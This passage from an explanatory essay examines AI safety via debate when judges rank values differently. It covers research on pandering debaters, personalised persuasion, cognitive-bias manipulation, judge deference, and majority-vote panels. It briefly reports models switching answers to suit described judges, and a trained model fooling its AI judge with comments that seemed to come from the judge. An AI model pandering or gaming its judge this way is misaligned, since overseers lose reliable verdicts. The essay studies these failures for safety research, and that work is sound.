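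The moves also work well together. With the price objection, Bob would have to persuade this judge to reverse the entire ranking, since only E ≻ P ≻ S leads to rejecting the cameras. Once he has restated the objection, he only has to persuade the judge to rank privacy above safety.

Whether changing a judge's priorities counts as exploitation depends on what the verdict is for. If it is meant to record the priorities the judge already had, changing them makes the record inaccurate. But Irving and Askell wanted to know what people would conclude after full reflection, and hearing reasons to reconsider one's priorities seems to be part of that. It would be odd to forbid debaters from offering such reasons. However, the training label is the same whether the judge was persuaded by a good argument or gave in to a clever speaker.

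### Do models argue what the judge wants to hear?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether models switch answers to suit the judge. They collected 300 questions without an agreed answer, of which 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

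To establish a model's prior belief, the researchers asked it each question five times, took the most common answer, and checked whether it gave the same answer when they reworded the question. They discarded every question on which any of the four models was inconsistent, which left 145.

They then wrote descriptions of judges likely to disagree with the model. For example, one model had ranked duty above retribution, so its judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The researchers told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked it to choose a side to defend.

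All four models frequently abandoned their own answer when they had a description of the judge, but rarely did so without one. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where there was no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, though the models were also following their instructions to win. That makes the result more relevant to debate, since debaters in training would have the same goal. But the result doesn't show that pandering succeeds. The debaters were given descriptions of judges, such as a vigilante, both when they were asked about sides and in their instructions for opening arguments, but the actual judge was always Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and never took on any of these personalities.

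Each side had three turns of about 200 words, and the models defended both sides of each question. The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. When both debaters wrote each round's arguments simultaneously, o3 had a rating of 110.7, Claude 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its prior belief and debates in which it argued against it, and all four did better when defending their own belief.

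This result may mean that pandering makes debaters less persuasive, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably had beliefs of its own that could also explain it. In the simultaneous debates, it favoured the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. Some of the questions were also one-sided, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, they would have done better defending those beliefs because it already agreed. The result would then be evidence that debaters benefit from arguing for what the judge really believes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because that would require judges who actually hold the opposing values.

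Another result seems to point the other way. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, and tended to rate those against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, as it does in people, though they doubt how far that comparison holds. A simpler possibility is that a model defending the less plausible side has to offer more evidence.

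The order of speaking also mattered. In some debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, and so had the last word in every round. Each pair of models had 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairings the second debater won far more than half. This fits the theory, in which a debater wins by making an argument that the other has no turn left to answer. The advantage also doesn't depend on the judge's values.

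### Voters on debate.org

There is better evidence that human judges favour the side they already agree with. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) uses a collection of 67,315 debates from debate.org, where users argued in rounds and other users voted. Many users had stated their political and religious views in their profiles, so the researchers could test whether a voter's beliefs or the debaters' language better predicted the vote.

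Researchers predicted which debater each voter would award more points in political debates between a liberal and a conservative. Always guessing the side, for or against, that won more often was right 50.9% of the time. Predictions based on features of the language, such as politeness and rhetorical questions, were right 59.6% of the time. Predictions based on which debater shared the voter's ideology were right 80.4% of the time, and adding the language features raised this only to 81.8%.

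Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was set up. Language features give the same prediction for everyone who votes on a debate, so predictions based on them could have been right at most 75.4% of the time. But predictions based on ideology were right more often than that.

On religion, Durmus and Cardie considered only voters who had changed their position during the debate, and predicted which side had convinced them. Predictions based on shared religious ideology were right 65.4% of the time, as were those based on the best combination of language features. Always guessing the more common winner was right 56.1% of the time. So shared beliefs were a strong guide to who got a voter's points on politics, but no better than language as a guide to who changed a voter's mind on religion. The two tests differ in both topic and outcome measured, so it isn't clear which explains the different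 results.

The political result is more relevant to AI debate because a judge gives a verdict whether or not they change their mind. A debater rewarded for winning verdicts would have a strong reason to take the judge's side. However, debate.org voters could see the debaters' profiles, so some may have voted for a fellow conservative or liberal regardless of the arguments. An AI debater with no public political identity couldn't benefit from that by changing what it argued.

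### Reframing an argument for another audience

Psychologists call it *moral reframing* when someone argues for a position by appealing to values that its usual opponents hold. In early experiments, American conservatives supported universal health care more when an article warned about uninsured people spreading disease than when it called health care a right. Liberals supported military spending more when an article presented the army as a way out of poverty. The differences were roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. People rarely do this unprompted. Of 93 liberals paid to write an argument that would convince conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do.

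Jansson and Strimling (2025) considered the existing evidence mixed and ran a broader test in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. In 2018, they asked Americans to rate their agreement with nine moral positions from −100 to 100, and again a week later. Before the second rating, one group read arguments based on care and fairness, another read arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, and a third read nothing. The final sample was 375 people.

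| Average change in agreement | No argument | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |

Compared with reading nothing, a suitable argument moved people by about eight or nine points on a 200-point scale. Conservatives responded to both kinds of argument, while liberals responded only to arguments from care and fairness. A debater who doesn't know the judge would therefore do best to argue from care and fairness. Knowing a person's politics would have given the debater almost no further advantage in this experiment.

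People's values differ less than their politics. In three experiments with 3,455 people, reported in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages about climate change that appealed to a person's actual top value modestly increased concern and support for policies, but messages written for the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

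Other studies also find that wrong guesses about an audience make messages less persuasive, while the benefit of right guesses is less certain. In *Green and Good?* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 US adults, matching climate messages to people's moral values didn't make the messages more effective, but readers saw mismatched messages as less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals with correct, incorrect or no personalisation. Incorrectly personalised appeals did worst in both of its studies, while correctly personalised ones beat generic appeals in only one.

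A debater therefore has to be fairly sure of the judge's values before tailoring an argument pays off. Suppose a correct guess raises its chance of winning by g and an incorrect one lowers it by l. If the guess is correct with probability p, tailoring pays only when

*p > l / (g + l).*

If a wrong guess hurts the debater twice as much as a right guess helps, the debater must guess right more than two thirds of the time to benefit on average.

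### Personalised persuasion by AI

Language models could guess a judge's values better than people do, and can easily write a separate argument for each judge. Researchers disagree about whether this makes them more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, in studies with 1,788 participants in total.

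The best-known result comes from actual debates in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions one side received basic demographic information about the other. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reports that GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of increasing its opponent's agreement than a human debater without it. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human debaters who received the information did no better than those who didn't.

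The 81.2% figure compares a personalised model with a person, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The paper originally described this difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later reported a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The estimated advantage is 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07), so personalisation may have helped a good deal or not at all. The participants also debated the model themselves, whereas a judge watches two debaters who can answer each other.

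A much larger experiment found that personalisation had only a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults took part in studies of conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. The studies tested three methods of personalisation. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial opinion and their explanation for it, which would often reveal something about their values. The other two also used demographic and political information to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method in any of the studies added more than one point.

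Telling models to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Telling them to use moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. Reframing may still work when done well, since the models may have done it clumsily or guessed the wrong values.

These results suggest that a debater would gain more from presenting a lot of evidence than from appealing to a judge's values. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Nobody challenged those claims, whereas an opponent in a debate would have a reason to. Appeals to values are harder to refute, so they might be relatively more attractive in a debate than in a one-sided conversation. However, debaters don't always adapt to the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025),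 their most common tactic was to cite conflicting evidence, whatever the judge's prior beliefs.

The evidence is also thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. Nearly a year later, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still described mixed results, with tailored messages doing better in some studies but adding little to a strong generic prompt in large ones. A small average effect could matter more in training than in a political campaign, because training reinforces whatever wins slightly more often, over very many debates. None of these studies trained debaters against real judges for long enough to test this.

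### Hiding and randomising judges

Debaters need information about the judge to switch answers or to choose arguments by the values they appeal to, so designers could withhold that information. When Carro and colleagues gave no description of the judge, the models mostly kept to their own answers, which is encouraging. But those models had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. With enough of that training, debaters would learn which answers most judges accept and pander to the majority instead of the individual judge.

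It is hard to hide a judge's values completely from debaters. In consultancy, the judge's questions may reveal what they care about. In the form of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge only reads and asks no questions along the way, but the wording of the original question can still reveal their values. Someone who asks whether a city should "spy on" its residents probably ranks privacy fairly high.

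A weak clue about a judge's values may not help the debater. Suppose 70% of judges accept the cameras and 30% reject them, and a clue identifies which group a judge belongs to with accuracy q for both groups. A debater who follows the clue wins with probability q, while one who ignores it and always recommends the cameras wins with probability 0.7. Following the clue helps only if q is above 0.7. But if judges are split 51 to 49, a clue that is right 52% of the time is worth following. So hiding information about the judge works worst when judges are almost evenly divided.

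This also suggests that designers could protect judges whose identity might leak by sometimes giving debaters false descriptions of the judge. With a 70–30 split and no other clues, descriptions that are wrong between 30% and 70% of the time give the debater no reason to switch answers. If they are wrong more than 70% of the time, the debater can gain by assuming the opposite. The studies in which mismatched messages backfired suggest that false descriptions might also discourage tailored arguments.

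Another measure is to choose the judge at random, though its effect depends on when the debaters learn who the judge is. If they learn this before choosing their answers, they can tailor both their answers and their arguments to the judge. If the judge is drawn after they have committed to their answers, they can tailor only their arguments. Drawing the judge after the debate has ended prevents both kinds of tailoring. The debaters then have to argue for any judge who might read the transcript, and the same transcript can go to judges with different rankings. None of the experiments above varied the timing, so it isn't known how much difference it would make in practice.

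A reward predictor could undo the benefit of hiding or shuffling the human judges. If one model trained on all their verdicts judges most of the debates, the debaters usually face the same judge and can learn its preferences.

Hiding the judge's identity from debaters also keeps them from tailoring their arguments in helpful ways, both when the question is a personal choice and when different judges would accept the same answer for different reasons.

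Neither measure prevents Bob from restating his price objection as an argument that affordable deletion systems leak. As long as Alice has no answer, the new argument wins with every judge who would have accepted the original, and with two more kinds of judge, so Bob can prefer it without knowing who is judging. The opponent has to counter this move, which takes enough turns to reply and a good reply that appeals to the same value.

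## Experiments with judges who start from opposed beliefs

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, but researchers can still recruit judges who start on opposite sides of such questions. These experiments show how debate affects a divided group, though the judges disagree about facts rather than about what matters most.

The case for debate on questions with an answer key became stronger in 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.) Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. When the same model also played a critic that attacked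 each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed 45% of the gap to training on the answer key itself. Elasky and colleagues found that their critic, where it helped, mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, and that one critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

Both teams leave open whether this extends to questions without checkable answers. In their standard instructions, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding lost it the reward. This is discouraging for value questions, since a debater told to admit that a question depends on the judge's values would face the same pressure. The critics also needed a word limit, because without one they won almost every debate by writing at length.

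### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from a survey of 650 people to act as judges. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed claims that scientific papers could settle, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. Judges could ask questions during the rounds.

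| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, instead measure debate's lead over consultancy. The lead among sceptics isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). The lead among mainstream judges is large partly because consultancy harmed their accuracy so much. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of their final answers were right, compared with 60.9% for sceptics in the same position.

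The judges also weren't randomly assigned to debate or consultancy. All 68 did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from having better or more practised judges. The seven-point gains don't depend on that comparison, but no control group simply answered twice, so it isn't clear how much judges would have improved just by reconsidering.

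Debate barely changed the accuracy gap between the two groups, which was 2.2 points before the debates and 2.1 after. The gap was already small, so debate had little room to narrow it. Someone can distrust vaccines in general and still judge a specific claim about mask fabric correctly.

The two groups could also have disagreed often despite their similar accuracy. Two judges who are each right about 70% of claims could agree on every claim, or on as few as 40% if they are never wrong about the same one. Rahman and colleagues report how often each group was right, but those figures don't show whether sceptics and mainstream judges gave the same verdicts.

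The study also tested AI judges by giving GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of an individual participant and telling it to judge as that person. These judges were right in 77.3% of debates, or 78.5% when the debaters had the same description of the judge. Human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%. So telling debaters about the judge did not make the verdicts less accurate, at least when both debaters had the information and neither had been trained to win.

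The personas made GPT-4o more accurate but no better at imitating the participants. After a debate, the model agreed with the corresponding participant 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% of the time without one. This is a reason for caution about replacing a varied group of human judges with simulated ones.

A further test used 184 claims about climate change, but all the judges were AIs, so it did not include people with opposed views on the subject. Consultancy made the judges more accurate when the consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Their accuracy varied less in debates.

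### Ten technical topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues created a much wider gap between their groups in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each of the 507 participants attended only one session.

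A session on supersonic aircraft went as follows:

1. The participant chose between two general statements, that humans have built aircraft that can reach the speed of sound or that they haven't managed to do so reliably. The researchers call people who chose the true statement *grounded* and the others *erroneous*, and kept the two groups roughly equal in size.
2. The participant chose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.
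3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific statements over three rounds, or a single copy argued for one of them as a consultant.
4. The participant chose between the specific statements again.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in consultancies, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

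The debate group started below 50%, so even random answers the second time would have improved its score, but the changes were far from random. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched away from it.

| Judges in debates | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded (47 people) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
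| Erroneous (45 people) | 20.0% | 44.4% |

The gap between the groups fell from about 42 points to 26. This is the hoped-for result, but the evidence is weak. Neither group's improvement is significant on its own, and by a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 16-point narrowing is about 19 points either way. The erroneous group also had more room to improve, and it still got more answers wrong than right.

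Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. If a debate about the 1970s ban convinces someone that supersonic airliners existed, they should also do better on a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which is not significantly better than guessing. The result is compatible with debate correcting the underlying belief, but also with debate having no effect.

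### Groups of human judges

In some sessions, people read the same debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, but the change wasn't significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, while confidence had risen from 65.8 to 71.1. In other sessions, one person discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. The human participants' accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither change was significant.

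Simulated majority voting did better. The researchers took the verdicts people had given individually before any discussion and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With verdicts weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements from before to after the debate are significant (p = 0.028).

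After the debate, the unweighted majority was right in 83% of the groups where most members had started with the true general belief, but in only 42% of the other groups. A vote magnifies whichever way most members lean, so it helps with a factual question only if they lean towards the truth. When judges rank values differently, no such truth is available, so the majority's verdict has to be interpreted in some other way.

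### AI judges who moved further apart

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges opposed beliefs by writing either the true or the false general statement into each model's instructions. All the judges then read the same debates.

| AI judge | Told the true belief: before → after | Told the false belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
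| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whatever they had been told to believe. The changes for Claude in this table are small enough to be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in all the experiments with several judges. In panels of three copies of Claude that discussed the case without having to agree, debate raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% for judges with the true belief and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% for judges with the false belief. Debate made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate whichever belief they had, so it doesn't always polarise judges.

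One possible explanation is that each debater had to build its case on the general belief that matched its side, so every transcript contained an argument for what the judge already believed. The judges' instructions may also have contributed, because each model was told to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Different models may have resolved that conflict differently, in which case the experiment partly measures how models follow instructions.

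Discussion had the opposite effect to debate. In the same three-judge panels, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among judges with the true belief and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among those with the false one. The judges were mostly conforming to the majority. Those in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

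Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, but it did not help panels made up of copies of Claude. The experiment changed the models and the personas at the same time, so it is unclear which helped.

With small open models as judges, the order of the arguments could decide the verdict. Google's Gemma-3-4B, which had been told the true belief, was right 94.8% of the time when the true side came first and 29.3% of the time when it came second.

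### Style without substance

Debaters may also be able to sway judges without knowing what they believe. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used one of four manipulations:

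- **Anchoring:** shaping the judge's view with information given early in the argument.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** dressing up ordinary points in technical or legal language.
- **Verbosity:** arguing at greater length.

The manipulations sometimes helped the side that was right and sometimes the side that was wrong. Taken together, they shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Separate estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant by itself, and there was no sign that one worked better than another.

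Such tactics probably have a smaller effect in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues first tried every manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept only those that moved at least one judge in the intended direction and none the other way. However, no one had trained the debaters to find the tactics that work best on people, which debate training might do.

Of the people who correctly identified the manipulated side, 48% chose it, compared with 63% of everyone else. This suggests that warning judges might help, but the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so people who had already decided against a debater may just have been more inclined to find fault with it.

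Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each of the four stories always used the same speaking order, so the gap may instead have arisen because two of the stories were harder than the others.

An effect of this size would make verdicts on value questions hard to interpret. Suppose 55% of judges favour the street cameras after a plainly written debate. If the 8.6-point shift carried over, that share would rise to about 64% if the pro-camera side used these tactics and fall to about 46% if the other side did. The majority verdict would then depend on which side used the tactics, even though the judges' rankings and the arguments were the same.

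### Taking the model's word for it

A judge may also lean towards an answer because a capable model gave it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, began by reanalysing an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model answered hard exam questions better than either could alone. On the factual questions, people sent fewer messages on average in conversations that ended in a right answer (4.5) than in those that ended in a wrong one (5.6). This would make sense if people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, but it provides no real oversight of a model that knows more than they do.

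In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave difficult two-choice questions to 192 people who could chat with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn each. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, so neither group did better on average than it would have by copying the model's answers.

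In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had several weeks to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and could research it online, and half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong.

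A full debate, which the study did not test, might do better. But judges will often know or guess which answer the model prefers, and may defer to it. Experimenters can detect deference on factual questions by including cases where the model is wrong. They can't use this check on questions of values, where there is no wrong answer, so they may not notice when a judge's verdict reflects the model's priorities instead of the judge's own.

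### Scoring a verdict without an answer key

Carro and colleagues explain that researchers keep to factual questions because the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as politically divisive ones, often have no agreed answer. The one debate experiment they mention with subjective questions, the earlier study of whether debaters pander to their judges, measured how persuasive the debaters were. They point out that changing judges' minds on such questions wouldn't show that the judges were judging better. They plan to study these questions separately, with measures such as bias and fairness.

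Value-based argumentation suggests some other measures. The first is whether a judge's verdict fits the judge's own ranking. An experiment could test this in four steps:

1. Work out each judge's ranking from their choices in other cases. If the researchers asked about the cameras themselves, the "ranking" might just restate the verdict.
2. Ask each judge which value each argument promotes and which arguments it attacks, because people often disagree with the theorist about this.
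3. Calculate which verdict the ranking supports.
4. Compare it with the judge's verdicts before and after a debate, and do the same for consultancy.

If debate works, judges who start from opposed beliefs should agree on more verdicts after it than before. In a consultancy, their verdicts may instead follow whichever side the consultant took.

A fair test needs questions on which the rankings divide more evenly than they do in the street camera example. There, five of the six rankings support the cameras, so if the rankings were equally common, judges who approved every proposal without reading anything would score 83%.

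An experiment should also check how judges reason. If they just side with the arguments for their favourite value, as some of Bodanza and Freidin's students may have done, only those who put safety first will approve the cameras. The two theories therefore disagree about three rankings: P ≻ S ≻ E, P ≻ E ≻ S and E ≻ S ≻ P. Testing judges who hold one of these rankings would show which theory better predicts people's decisions.

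A debate may change a judge's ranking of values as well as the verdict, so the researchers would need to measure the ranking again afterwards. If the ranking has changed and now fits the verdict, the debate may have prompted useful reflection, or the judge may have adjusted the ranking to justify the verdict. Asking again a few weeks later, about new cases, would help to tell reflection from justification.

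Agreement on factual sub-questions is easier to measure, since these have known answers. After a debate about the cameras, the researchers could ask every judge how long the city keeps the footage and what the deletion system costs. Both groups should become more accurate, and any gap between them should shrink. If judges who put privacy first still say that the city stores the footage for years, part of the apparent dispute about values is about facts.

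The gap between the groups' final verdicts is harder to interpret. For a factual question, a good debate should narrow it. For a question of values, a good debate may widen it. Take one group of judges with the ranking P ≻ S ≻ E and another with E ≻ P ≻ S, and see how their verdicts change as a debate brings in the four arguments:

| Arguments heard so far | P ≻ S ≻ E | E ≻ P ≻ S | Gap in approval |
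|---|---|---|---|
| a and b: less crime, but everyone on film | Reject | Reject | 0 points |
| a to c: the city deletes the footage | Approve | Approve | 0 points |
| a to d: deletion costs too much | Approve | Reject | 100 points |

The groups of judges disagree only once the debaters discuss the downsides of deletion. An experimenter who measured success by agreement would therefore prefer a debate that ended too early, before the debaters raised those downsides.

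Researchers should therefore compare g, the observed difference in approval between the two groups, with g*, the difference that the judges' rankings support. A debate has helped if it reduces |g − g*|. If g* is 100 points and g grows from 10 to 60, |g − g*| falls from 90 to 40. This measure only makes sense alongside the factual questions, because two groups can also move apart when each believes a different falsehood.

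As a judge, GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given, which is a failure on factual questions, where one answer is correct. If the instructions had instead given judges value rankings that support different answers, the same movement could mean that each judge was applying its ranking more reliably.

It could also mean that the model was following its instructions and ignoring the debate. Leaving out an argument would help check this. Without d, a judge with the ranking E ≻ P ≻ S should approve the cameras, so a judge who rejects them with or without d isn't responding to the arguments. A second check is to rewrite one side in the style of Liu and colleagues' manipulations, which should not change a verdict based on the judge's values.

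A study of this kind would have to be large. Carro and colleagues had about 45 people in each group, and the change they observed in the gap had a margin of error of about 19 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take roughly 170 people per group, or about a thousand to cover all six rankings of three values. AI judges with assigned rankings would be much cheaper, but when Rahman and colleagues gave a model personas, it was no better at predicting real people's verdicts after a debate than it was without them.

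## Panels of judges with different rankings

Developers could give each debate to several judges and reward the debater most of them prefer. An argument for doing this on factual questions dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved that a majority of moderately reliable voters can be more reliable than any one of them. Irving and Askell had this theorem in mind when they asked, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, whether teams of judges could succeed where individuals are too weak.

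### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem has three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out:

- The question has a correct answer, which doesn't depend on how the panel votes.
- Each judge is right with the same probability p, which is above ½.
- The judges' errors are independent.

If all three hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the panel (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For example, if three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With seven such judges, the majority is right 87.4% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, larger panels do worse. The majority is then right 35.2% of the time with three judges and 29.0% with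 seven.

Judges of an AI debate are unlikely to make independent errors, because they all read the same transcript. A misleading argument can fool them together even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that 90% of transcripts are clear enough for each judge to be right 75% of the time, while the other 10% are misleading and each judge is right only 25% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time on average. A majority vote is right 77.5% of the time with three judges and 84.4% with seven, but no panel can do better than 90%, because adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely on the misleading transcripts.

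Judges with different backgrounds help a panel because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. But they may also rank values differently, which would cast doubt on the premise that there is a correct answer.

### The same arithmetic applied to values

Take the earlier population, in which 70% of residents accept the street cameras and 30% reject them because of their values. If the judges are residents picked at random, the majority verdicts come out as follows:

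| Judges on the panel | Verdicts for the cameras | Verdicts against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

These are the same numbers as before, but here the panel removes a minority's view instead of an error. The minority's view still appears in 30% of the training records when one random judge decides each debate, but in almost none when a panel of 25 decides, unless the developers keep the individual votes.

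Some philosophers think that value questions have correct answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the theorem doesn't need a universal moral truth, and a norm that a society has already settled on would be enough. Another option is to ask a question that has a correct answer, such as "Which verdict do most residents' rankings support?" If each judge applies their own ranking correctly 90% of the time, 66% of votes will favour the cameras (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and a large panel will nearly always identify the majority's position. But the panel is then an opinion poll, and its accuracy is no evidence that the 30% are wrong.

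Some other arguments for majority rule don't assume a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and breaks a tie when a single vote changes. Majority rule also leaves the fewest people on the losing side.

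That last argument works best when everyone has the same amount at stake. If 70 residents each gain one unit of benefit from the cameras and 30 each lose three, the majority installs them at a net loss of 20 units. To maximise the total benefit, each vote would need a weight proportional to the voter's stake. In Ruth and Daniel's family, their mother has the most at stake but hasn't had a vote.

### One panel, two decisions

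Even when every vote counts equally, the verdict can depend on what the panel votes on. Suppose Ana, Omar and Lena judge the street camera debate. As before, a judge rejects the cameras only if they rank economy above privacy and privacy above safety.

| Judge | Ranking | Economy above privacy? | Privacy above safety? | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | E ≻ P ≻ S | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Omar | E ≻ S ≻ P | Yes | No | Install |
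| Lena | P ≻ S ≻ E | No | Yes | Install |
| Majority | | Yes | Yes | Install |

The judges would vote two to one to install the cameras. If they voted on each pair of values instead, economy would beat privacy, privacy would beat safety, and economy would beat safety, each by two to one. The panel's ranking would then be E ≻ P ≻ S, under which it should reject the cameras.

Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. In the legal version, a court must hold a defendant liable if and only if two conditions are met. Most judges think the first condition is met and most think the second is, but only one judge thinks both are. The court will find the defendant liable if it votes on each condition separately, but not if it votes directly on liability.

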